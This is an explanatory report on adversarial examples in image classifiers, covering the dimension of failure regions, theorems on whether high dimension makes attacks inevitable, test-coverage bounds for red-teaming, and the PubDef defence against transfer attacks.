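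The starting noise does not determine every result. For the most robust networks, the same procedure gives a participation ratio of only about 250. Gradient ascent has to move the noise much further before these networks classify it with high confidence, and the samples lose much of their even spread in the process. In a few classes with especially low ratios, between 80 and 140 in the most robust network shown, people can recognise a horse, a dog or a deer in the samples.

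Another appendix starts the search from natural images and measures how far they must move to reach the "truck" manifold. The distances are slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them across networks, so the finding that class regions are close by does not depend on starting from noise. The appendix gives no participation ratio for these samples. In a standard network, though, the photographs barely move, so their variances stay nearly the same and their participation ratio is probably close to that of the original photographs, far below 3,060. The participation ratio would then give two very different dimensions for the same class region in the same network, depending on where the search began.

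The comparison with people has a similar problem. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs from a dataset to represent what people recognise as a cat, but people also recognise cats in photographs with faint noise, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. If the dataset contained many noisy copies of every photograph, each image's nearest neighbours would be copies of the same photograph, and the 2NN estimator would measure the dimension of the noise. A fair comparison would sample everything people accept as a cat, since the network's manifold includes everything the network accepts. The network would presumably still accept many more images, because its samples look like noise to a person, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 does not measure how many more.

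### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to vulnerability with a simplified model. They replace the perceptual manifold with a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions, centred on a random point in a D-dimensional image space, and ask how far another random point is from it. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each of these adds 1/6 on average, because the point and the centre both vary with a variance of 1/12. The second term covers the other directions and is zero unless the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

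For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and the simulation draws radii between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. The expected squared distance to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is 3,052/6, or about 509. It falls to 470 with 250 dimensions and 262 with 1,500. With all 3,072, the first term vanishes and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, whereas the simulation gives about 50. The formula gives a lower value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, although the ellipsoid is much narrower in some directions than in others.

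Random points get closer to the ellipsoid as its dimension rises, but not close enough for a typical attack. Under the standard CIFAR-10 budget, an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, so the squared length of the change is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much too far away to reach with a change that small. The regions of standard networks are much nearer than the ellipsoid model predicts, with measured squared distances close to zero, so their high dimension alone cannot explain how near they are.

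The distance to a region depends on its size as well as its dimension. A sphere with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 10 would be at a squared distance of about 159, whereas one with a radius of 22 would be at about 0.4. For the same reason, a high-dimensional region need not fill most of the space. A cube with sides of 0.99 has as many dimensions as a cube with sides of 1, but in 3,072 dimensions it has only about one 25-trillionth of the volume. The standard network's ten manifolds all have a measured dimension of about 3,060, but they cannot overlap, because no image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so on average each one fills at most a tenth of the image space. A region can be close to every image without being large, just as a thin web running through a room can be close to every point in it.

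### The correlation across networks

The main evidence for the theory comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks. Salvatore and colleagues compared the average dimension of each network's manifolds with the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random noise was farther from those manifolds. A smaller comparison on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

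None of the developers had tried to reduce the dimension of the manifolds, so deliberate reduction does not explain the correlation, but something other than dimension still could. Training against attacks pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. If it also pushes them away from noise, gradient ascent has to move further, and its samples become less like noise. Robustness, distance and dimension would then change together even if dimension had no effect on robustness. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to lower the dimension directly and see whether robustness improves, which Salvatore and colleagues suggest but do not test.

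A network also doesn't need low-dimensional manifolds to gain some robustness. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. But Salvatore and colleagues think networks cannot become completely robust without manifolds as low-dimensional as those of people. Researchers cannot test that claim on any existing network, because even the most robust ones in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues have participation ratios of about 250.

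The earlier slicing experiments found the opposite relationship, with higher-dimensional class regions in the networks that best withstood noise and other corruptions. Both results can be correct, because random corruption is different from deliberate attack and slicing measures a different quantity from the participation ratio. A claim that robust networks have low-dimensional class regions therefore has to specify the kind of robustness and the kind of dimension.

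Researchers can vary the ambient dimension more directly by using images of different sizes. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this across several network designs and found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension rises. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry combined with the data distribution, or the design of the networks.

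### Why the estimates run from 2 to over 130,000

Part of the range comes from input size, since a small digit image has 784 values and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528. Some also comes from the perturbation budget, since Tramèr and colleagues counted only changes within a length of 5, whereas the slicing and sampling methods accept an image at any distance. The methods also count different things. On the tilted plane, a perpendicular change counts only if it achieves a fixed share of the gradient step's effect, which keeps the number low. The participation ratio counts every direction in which samples vary and is highest for pure noise.

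The table lists the main estimates of adversarial dimension and of the dimension of ordinary images. An estimate of adversarial dimension can replace the full ambient dimension in a calculation of pointwise coverage only if the failing inputs also lie close to a set of that lower dimension.

| Estimate | Ambient dimension | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 784 | Perpendicular changes per digit that fool two convolutional networks, at a budget of 5 | Tramèr and colleagues |
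| About 25 | 784 | The same for two fully connected networks | Tramèr and colleagues |
| 22 | 1,000 | Separate groups of up to ten app features that fool two malware detectors | Tramèr and colleagues |
| 4.36 (normal example: 1.53) | Not applicable | Growth in the number of neighbours around one adversarial example, in an illustration | Ma and colleagues |
| About 10% of the input | 150,528 | Share of random dimensions below which attacks succeed much less often | Godfrey and colleagues |
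| Over 3,000 | 3,072 | Effective dimension of a class region, from random slices with no budget | Fort and colleagues |
| About 10 and 20 | 3,072 | Participation ratio and 2NN estimate for real photographs of one class | Salvatore and colleagues |
| About 250 | 3,072 | Participation ratio of samples that start as noise, for the most robust networks | Salvatore and colleagues |
| At least 500 | 3,072 | 2NN estimate for such samples, for a standard network | Salvatore and colleagues |
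| About 3,060 | 3,072 | Participation ratio of the same samples; pure noise would score about 3,063 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Over 130,000 | 150,528 | Participation ratio for a standard ImageNet network; pure noise would score about 130,800 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| Over 135,000 | 150,528 | Participation ratio for CLIP, with real captions and with random letters | Salvatore and colleagues |

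## Does high dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

The measurements of adversarial dimension describe particular networks, so a better network might have smaller failing regions or none. But several theorems published since 2018 imply that, in enough dimensions, almost every input has an adversarial example close by for every classifier of a certain kind. If the theorems apply to real systems, some failures remain after any amount of training, which is one step of the geometric argument.

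The theorems rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

### A short step on a high-dimensional sphere

A strip stretching from the equator to about 640 km north of it, a tenth of the Earth's radius, covers 5% of the Earth's surface. The strip and the southern hemisphere together cover 55%, so the other 45% is more than 640 km from the southern hemisphere.

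On a sphere with more dimensions, the same step leaves a much smaller share over. With a radius of 1 and a step of 0.1, that share is about 16% in 100 dimensions, 0.26% in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image, and 1.5 in 100 million in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The share shrinks because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With n coordinates, the typical size of each is 1/√n, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.018 in 3,072. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates. In 3,072 dimensions, a height of 0.1 is more than five times the typical value, so almost no points are that high. The choice of pole is arbitrary, so almost all points lie close to any equator you draw.

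An isoperimetric inequality extends this result from hemispheres to sets of any shape. Among all sets that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when you add every point within a distance ε of it. For any set that covers at least half of the sphere, the share of points more than ε away is therefore at most

√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential term is about 2 in 10 million, and the whole expression is about 1.3 in 10 million. Even if a set covers only 1% of this sphere, about 99.9% of all points on the sphere are within 0.1 of it.

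### From the sphere to a classifier

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies the inequality to a classifier that labels every point on the sphere. If the label c covers at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half, so almost every point lies within ε of a point with a label other than c. An example of class c is safe only if it is one of the few points farther than ε from all the other labels.

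The number of examples that fall among these safe points depends on how tightly the class clusters. Let V_c be the peak density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. V_c is 1 for an even spread, and 10 if the examples are ten times as dense at their densest point. The share of the class that is safe can be at most V_c times the share of the sphere that is safe. A random example of class c is therefore either misclassified or within ε of an adversarial example, with a probability of at least

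1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it also covers future networks. It even covers perfect classifiers, because Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, whether or not that label is correct. If two classes touch, a perfect classifier has "adversarial examples" all along the border. These are errors only if a change of size ε is too small to alter the true class.

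For a class spread evenly over the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem guarantees that all but about 1 in 10 million points are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 0.1. If V_c is 10 million, the formula gives a negative probability, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

A class can easily reach a density of 10 million in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose it fills a cap that extends from the north pole to within 0.1 of the equator. In three dimensions this cap would cover 45% of the sphere, but in 3,072 it covers 1.5 parts in 100 million, so V_c is about 70 million. If a second class fills the matching cap around the south pole and the classifier divides the sphere at the equator, every example is at least 0.1 from the boundary, and an attacker with a smaller budget can never succeed. The dimension is the same as for the evenly spread class, but here a gap separates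 the classes.

### Images in a cube

Images lie in a cube instead of on a sphere, since each of their n values is between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for the cube. For straight-line distance, the guaranteed probability is

1 − U_c × exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U_c is the peak density of the class in the cube. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.

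This formula doesn't contain the dimension, n. If a class fills the cube evenly, its U_c is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough to move more than 99% of its examples to another label in any number of dimensions. The same change can be harder to see in higher dimensions. Spread evenly over the image, it alters each value by 0.018 in a CIFAR-10 photograph and by 0.0026 in an ImageNet one.

Clustering weakens this guarantee too. If every value in a class of CIFAR-10 images stays within a range of width 0.99, the peak density is at least 25 trillion, and the theorem guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 3. If the width is 0.5, the budget must reach about 26, nearly half the length of the cube's longest diagonal.

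High dimension guarantees even less when the budget limits the change to any single value, as in most tests of image networks. A classifier might choose between two labels by checking whether one value is above 0.5. An attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255 can flip the label only if that one value is within 8/255 of 0.5. The images that already have a given label or can be changed to it therefore fill only 53% of the cube, whether an image has ten values or ten million. The inequality that Shafahi and colleagues prove also gives 53% as the minimum, and this example shows that no proof could raise it.

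They also consider an attacker who may change any k values by any amount. Of these budgets, this is the closest to swapping a few words in a text. The guaranteed probability is then 1 − 2U_c × exp(−k²/n). For an evenly spread class in 3,072 dimensions, changing 150 values is enough for more than 99.8% of examples.

To isolate the effect of dimension, Shafahi and colleagues enlarge handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. An enlarged digit of 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 dimensions instead of 784, but contains no new information. They prove that if a change of length 5 is enough to defeat every possible classifier on the original digits, a change of length 10 is enough on the enlarged ones, and vice versa. Each enlarged digit is also twice as far from an all-black image as the original, so the limit on robustness is unchanged relative to that distance.

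In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, networks with ordinary training became easier to fool as the digit images got larger, but adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling. Networks for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have slightly fewer dimensions than the enlarged digits, were much easier to fool whichever way they were trained. Shafahi and colleagues think the main reason is that photographs are more complex and cluster less tightly. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the limit depends on the data, how much the attacker may change an input, and how that change is measured. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can also avoid the limit, although an attacker could still make it give that answer.

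### Classifiers that already make errors

Other theorems count only genuine errors, so they have to assume the classifier makes some. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in 500 dimensions. A network had to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, each data point lay on.

After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points on the inner sphere and followed the gradient of the loss along its surface, so every altered point stayed on that sphere. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

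Their theorem links the error rate to the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, they would all have to lie in a single round cap. If the cap has a share μ of the sphere, the average distance to it is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. To double that distance, the developer would have to reduce the error rate to about 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and their measured distances were all close to this limit.

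The limit disappears if the error rate is zero. One of the three designs, a "quadratic network", has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary, which suits the task well. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on unlimited points, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but its ellipsoid had the wrong width along more than 300 of its 500 axes, and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a robust classifier for the two spheres. So 500 dimensions do not make adversarial examples inevitable, even on the task that Gilmer and colleagues built to demonstrate the problem.

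*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to other kinds of data. Let h(α, ε) be the smallest possible share of inputs within ε of a region that itself contains at least a share α of inputs. If a classifier has an error rate of α, then at least a share h(α, ε) of inputs are within ε of an error.

This follows almost directly from the definition, so the theorem is informative only if h is large for the data in question. If each of an input's values follows an independent standard normal distribution, h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below x. With an error rate α of 1% and a maximum change ε of 4, about 95% of inputs are close enough to an error for such a change to reach it. A change of 4 is fairly small in 3,072 dimensions, where a typical input has a length of 55.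 For data that vary a lot in a few directions and little in others, h can be barely larger than α.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers into an image. The random numbers follow independent normal distributions, and the generator is smooth, which means that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, the share of images whose label an attacker can switch with a change of length η or less is at least

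1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this share is 83%. The altered image is also one the generator can produce, so it may still look natural.

The relevant dimension is d, the length of the random list, not the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length is about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is about 20% of the average image length when d is 100, but only about 2% when d is 10,000.

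They also prove that adversarial changes can transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no class is too close to half of the total, the share of images on which a single change is guaranteed to switch both labels is only 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier. Two accurate classifiers would therefore share adversarial examples for most of the generated images, even if they work in completely different ways.

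To compare the theorem with real networks, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with a d of 100 on CIFAR-10. Their bound implies that an attacker can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images by changing each image by at most 10% of its length. A change of 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained network on a quarter of the images. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36%, and the most robust of three networks failed at 1.4%. These networks are far more fragile than the theorem requires, so most of their fragility must have another cause.

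The theorem also implies that if human vision withstands small changes to an image, then natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large d.

The theorems differ in the data they assume and in what they count as a failure:

| Result | Data | Classifier | What counts as an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with a limited peak density, on a sphere or in a cube | Any, including a perfect one | A nearby input without the original's label |
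| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | Any, including a perfect one | A nearby input that receives a different label from the original |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points on two spheres | One that makes some errors | A nearby input that the classifier gets wrong |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | Any data for which small regions expand quickly | One that makes some errors | A nearby input that the classifier gets wrong |

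These definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to alter the true class. They differ most for a perfect classifier, which has no adversarial examples under the definition in the last two rows.

### Do real images meet the conditions?

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most derivations assume simple artificial data, such as uniform distributions or mixtures of normal distributions. Whether the theorems apply to photographs depends on how quickly error regions expand in real image collections.

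Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated h from the images themselves in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They searched for an error region that contains a given share of the images and takes in as few new ones as possible when it expands. For the case where the limit applies to the change in each pixel value, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They measured this region on separate test images. Any region found this way gives an upper estimate of h, because a better search might find one that expands less.

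On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images and expanded to 18.1%. They also looked for a larger region to match the error rate of a robust network that Madry and colleagues presented in 2017. This region contained 14.2% of the images and expanded to 29.2%. The network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images and 53.0% under attack. Concentration therefore forces a classifier with a similar error rate to fail on at most about 29% of images, and it doesn't explain the rest of the network's failures. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3, the gap was much smaller. The best region expanded to 8.3% of images, and the network failed on 10.7%.

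Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found error regions that expand much less. They divide the image space with a single flat cut and count everything on one side as an error. On CIFAR-10, their region grew from 5.2% of test images to 6.3% at the same limit of 8/255. On digits, it grew from 1.25% to 1.75% at a limit of 0.3, so the small gap found earlier on digits was mostly due to a weaker search. On artificial normal data, where the exact answer is 84.13%, their method estimated 84.18%, while the earlier method found no useful region.

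A flat cut works well because real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a classifier misclassifies only the darkest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can lower a photograph's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only photographs that were already almost dark enough are at risk. On the sphere, the data vary equally little in every direction, so a short step is enough to cross any cut through the middle.

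Prescott and colleagues construct such a classifier on paper, by taking the true labels and making them wrong inside the error region, and they say that it may not be learnable. Their estimates therefore do not show that anyone can train one. The estimates do rule out the claim that concentration of measure alone makes today's networks fragile on these images. A shortage of training data or a weakness in the training method could still prevent developers from doing better.

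*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its examples in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises. The rate depends on the attacker's budget. This condition is not sufficient on its own, but if the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, as with the two polar caps. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes adversarial examples hard to avoid. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" instead.

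### The effect of image size

In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real image classes are localized in this sense. They drew a box around all the images in a class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary independently, and calculated its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45, compared with 1 for the whole image space. At 96 by 96 pixels, the equivalent sides were 0.05. The boxes also shrank at higher resolution for photographs of food and for AI-generated pictures.

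With boxes this small, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for any realistic attack. Even for the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker would have to change a typical value by about 0.5, half the full range, for the guaranteed probability to rise above zero. In the experiments, successful attacks usually changed a typical value by 0.001 to 0.01.

The boxes may be too small, since each class of seeds had only 300 original photographs and the team made the rest by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the estimated rate at which volume shrinks would have to be more than a thousand times too high for the theorem to apply.

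They then attacked 192 networks, covering four designs, four kinds of training or defence, four image sizes and three datasets. For each dataset and size, they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change per value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures. So larger images were easier to attack, even though the theorems that predict this do not apply to these images.

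Measured as straight-line length, however, the necessary change for the food photographs grew from about 2.0 to about 5.2, because the larger image has 39 times as many values. If the classes filled the cube evenly, the theory would predict a roughly constant length and a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change. If the larger images were just enlarged copies of the smaller ones, the mean squared change need not fall at all. The measurements fall between these two cases.

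The geometry does not force networks to become more fragile as images grow from 64 to 256 pixels a side. A developer could shrink each large image by averaging blocks of 16 pixels and pass it to a network trained on small images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared size of an attacker's change, so the combined system would be at least as robust by that measure as the small network. It would lose whatever accuracy the finer detail provides. Some of the extra fragility may therefore be unavoidable for a network that uses that detail, and some may come from the way networks use it.

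Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that the extra change needed to force one particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible in relative terms as the dimension rises. The proof needs assumptions like those of Shafahi and colleagues, and also assumes that every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. In the experiments, forcing a chosen label required about 2 to 4 times the mean squared change needed to cause any error. The absolute difference shrank as the images grew, but the ratio did not always fall.

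### Existing, nearby and easy to find

The claim that adversarial examples are inevitable can mean that failures exist, that they lie close to most inputs, or that attackers can find them easily, and each of these requires different evidence.

Failures exist whenever a classifier's error rate is above zero, as it almost certainly is for any large AI system. Showing this does not require a theorem about dimension. High dimension alone does not guarantee failures, since the quadratic network had none in 500 dimensions.

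The theorems mainly support the claim that failures lie close to most inputs, but only for data that are spread out in the right way. The image datasets researchers have tested do not appear to meet this condition. The evidence that failures lie close to most photographs comes from attacks on trained networks, so it doesn't settle whether a future network could avoid such failures.

None of the four theorems provides a way to find the failures. On the two spheres, 20 million random tests found nothing, while a search that followed the gradient found errors near random starting points. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, and Shafahi and colleagues mention computational difficulty as one reason attacks might fail even if adversarial examples exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that efficient attacks exist when the values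 of an input are independent of one another and the error rate is not negligible, but this doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The evidence that attackers can usually find failures easily by following gradients comes from observing trained networks.

The theorems also don't imply that a classifier has many separate failures. In 500 dimensions, a single cap that contains 1% of the sphere is within a distance of 0.2 of about 98% of all points. If a classifier failed only on that cap, almost every input would have an adversarial example nearby, but all of these examples would belong to one flaw. A tester who knew the cap's centre and radius could identify every failing input with a single calculation.

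## How many tests would it take to cover a region of known dimension?

Pointwise coverage requires every failing input to lie within a stated distance r of one the red team tried. Cox and Bunzel judge full coverage infeasible but do not calculate how many tests it would take. The minimum is easy to calculate for a region with a simple shape.

### The covering bound

Each test accounts for all the inputs within a distance r of it, and these form a ball of radius r. Suppose the failing region is itself a ball, with d dimensions and a radius of R. Its volume is (R/r)ᵈ times that of one small ball. The small balls must fill the region between them, so the number of tests N satisfies

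N ≥ (R/r)ᵈ.

The true minimum is usually higher, because round balls have to overlap to leave no gaps. We can find a number that is always enough by placing tests in the region one at a time, each more than r from all the others, until no more fit. Every point in the region is then within r of a test. Balls of radius r/2 around the tests do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + r/2, so there are at most (2R/r + 1)ᵈ tests.

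The table gives the lower bound for two sizes of region. The figure of 25 dimensions comes from Tramèr and colleagues' digit networks, while 250 is the participation ratio for robust CIFAR-10 networks and 3,060 is the ratio for standard ones. The last column shows how many independent examples would span a flat region of the same dimension.

| Dimension d | Tests to cover, R/r = 2 | Tests to cover, R/r = 10 | Examples to span |
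|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | At least 4 | At least 100 | 2 |
| 25 | At least 34 million | At least 10²⁵ | 25 |
| 250 | At least 2 × 10⁷⁵ | At least 10²⁵⁰ | 250 |
| 3,060 | At least 10⁹²¹ | At least 10³⁰⁶⁰ | 3,060 |

With 250 dimensions or more, covering the region is infeasible at either ratio. With 25 dimensions, feasibility depends on the ratio. At a ratio of 2, the lower bound is 34 million tests, which a computer testing a thousand images a second would finish in about nine hours. The true minimum could be much higher, since the upper bound is 3 × 10¹⁷. At a ratio of 10, covering the region would take more than 300 million years even at a billion tests a second.

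The cheque reader shows which row applies. Suppose the decision boundary on the tilted plane is at a distance of 1 and the budget is 5. A change to the 7 then causes a failure if its length is at most 5 and it moves the image at least 1 along the gradient. These changes include a ball of radius 2, centred 3 units along the gradient, so R/r is 2 if the stated distance is 1. The tester therefore needs at least 34 million tests within the span of the 25 perpendicular adversarial changes.

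But the failing region has all 784 dimensions, and almost all of the failing images are more than 4 units away from that span. Covering the whole region takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ tests, or about 10²³⁶, if we ignore the limits on pixel values. A tester who relied on the figure of 25 would greatly underestimate how many tests pointwise coverage takes.

### Spanning a region instead of covering it

If the failing changes all lie in a flat subspace of d dimensions, any d independent examples are enough to determine the whole subspace, because every other change in it is a weighted sum of those examples. A repair that makes the network insensitive to changes in that subspace then fixes every failure in it, including untested ones.

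On the tilted plane, this works perfectly. The 25 perpendicular changes are the edges of a 25-dimensional cube whose diagonal is the gradient, so the gradient lies in their span. If the bank filters out each image's component in those 25 directions before the image reaches the network, no change to the image can raise the loss. Twenty-five examples are therefore enough to block a region that would take 10²³⁶ tests to cover, although filtering out the gradient alone would also have been enough.

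A real filter of this kind would remove some information about the digit. It would also work imperfectly, because a network's loss curves away from the tilted plane. The gradient differs from one image to the next, so a filter designed for one 7 may do little for another. Developers usually retrain the network instead. Only an experiment can show whether the retraining protects the rest of the span.

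Cox and Bunzel rely on both ways of counting. Their case against full coverage assumes that every overlap needs a test, but their advice to avoid surrogates with overlapping subspaces assumes that a tester can learn something about nearby untried attacks from one surrogate's attacks.

### PubDef: training on four attacks out of 264

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that depends on this kind of generalisation. The attacker downloads a public image model, builds adversarial examples on it and sends them to a private target, but cannot train a network or query the target many times. With 24 public models and 11 attack methods, there are 264 possible attacks on each image.

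The defender trains the target on ordinary images and on adversarial ones built on a few of the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues grouped the public models by training method: normal training, training against attacks with a per-pixel budget, training against attacks with a straight-line budget, and training against corruptions such as noise. For CIFAR-10, they used one model from each group. For ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, they used three models because they found few public ones trained with a straight-line budget. The defender's training used only one attack method, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the image within the budget.

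Without a defence, accuracy on test images under the most successful of all 264 attacks was zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images, undefended | Accuracy on unaltered images, PubDef | Accuracy under the worst attack, PubDef | Accuracy under the worst attack, best rival tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 39.1% |
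| ImageNet | 80.4% | 78.6% | 63.0% | 36.2% |

The attacks left out of training did little extra damage. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower under the worst of all 264 attacks than under the worst training attack. The gap was 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised robustness by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much.

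Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the transfer attacks lie in a low-dimensional subspace or cluster in a small part of the space the budget allows, so that a few examples are enough to learn from. Otherwise, they say, the network might learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on, or training might push it to resist every change within the budget and lower its accuracy, as ordinary adversarial training does. They think the first problem occurs on some images and explains the small gap between training attacks and new ones.

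They looked for the subspace with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a sample. For three random CIFAR-10 images, they analysed the changes made by all 264 attacks, both together and by group. In the two groups of models trained against attacks, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variance.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each of those groups has four models, so 11 methods produce only 44 changes, which can vary in at most 43 directions regardless of the network. If the changes were all perpendicular and equally long, it would take 39 directions to capture 90% of the variance. The count of 15 shows that the attacks resemble one another, but some of that resemblance is unsurprising because each model accounts for 11 of the 44 changes in its group.

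The subspace also does not explain where the defence generalises. Attacks built on normally trained models clustered least, with an average cosine of 0.04 between them, yet leaving them out of training reduced robustness by only 5.2 points. Attacks built on models trained with a straight-line budget clustered most tightly, and leaving them out reduced robustness by 28.5 points. Leaving out the corruption group reduced it by 31.7 points. A defender can easily learn a tight cluster from a few examples, but those examples must come from that cluster.

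Protection can also be one-way. A network trained only against attacks from the straight-line group was more than 80% accurate against those from the per-pixel group, but training against the per-pixel group gave little protection against straight-line attacks. The choice of surrogates also matters. When Sitawarin and colleagues picked a random model from each group, robustness on CIFAR-10 averaged 77.3%, compared with 88.6% for their own selection. When they also left the mix of groups to chance, it fell to 62.9%. This gives some support to Cox and Bunzel's advice to vary the surrogates, although these surrogates varied in how developers had trained them and were used for training instead of testing.

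*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that training matters more than design. PGD attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 image network fooled a robust version of the same design only 0.4% of the time. Attacks built on the robust version fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

PubDef did not remove the adversarial regions. The defended network's accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could follow the network's own gradient. The training had protected the network against perturbations in the directions found using public models, but small perturbations in other directions could still make it fail.

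### What became of the defence

Sitawarin and colleagues presented PubDef at ICLR in 2024. Later researchers seem to have tested its central idea more than the defence itself. For example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares attacks built on several surrogates against five defences, none of which is PubDef.

Attacks that combine many surrogates have become stronger. PubDef held up well against attacks that combined four public models, which did slightly worse than attacks using the best single one. But *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 surrogates and, with a common attack method, raised the average success rate against eight ImageNet targets from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with 20. PubDef was not among the targets, so its resistance to such attacks is unknown. The gradients of different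 surrogates were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.01, which suggests that each new public model can add a new direction to the span.

The closest successor is a defence for speech recognition in *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026). Many organisations adapt a public speech model to their own language and keep the adapted version private. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks built on the public model raised the average word error rate of the private ones from 16.4% to 92.6%. Like PubDef, their defence trains the private model against attacks built on the public one. It also keeps the private model's internal activations stable under attack. Their analysis of the training step treats the adversarial subspace around each recording as a single direction.

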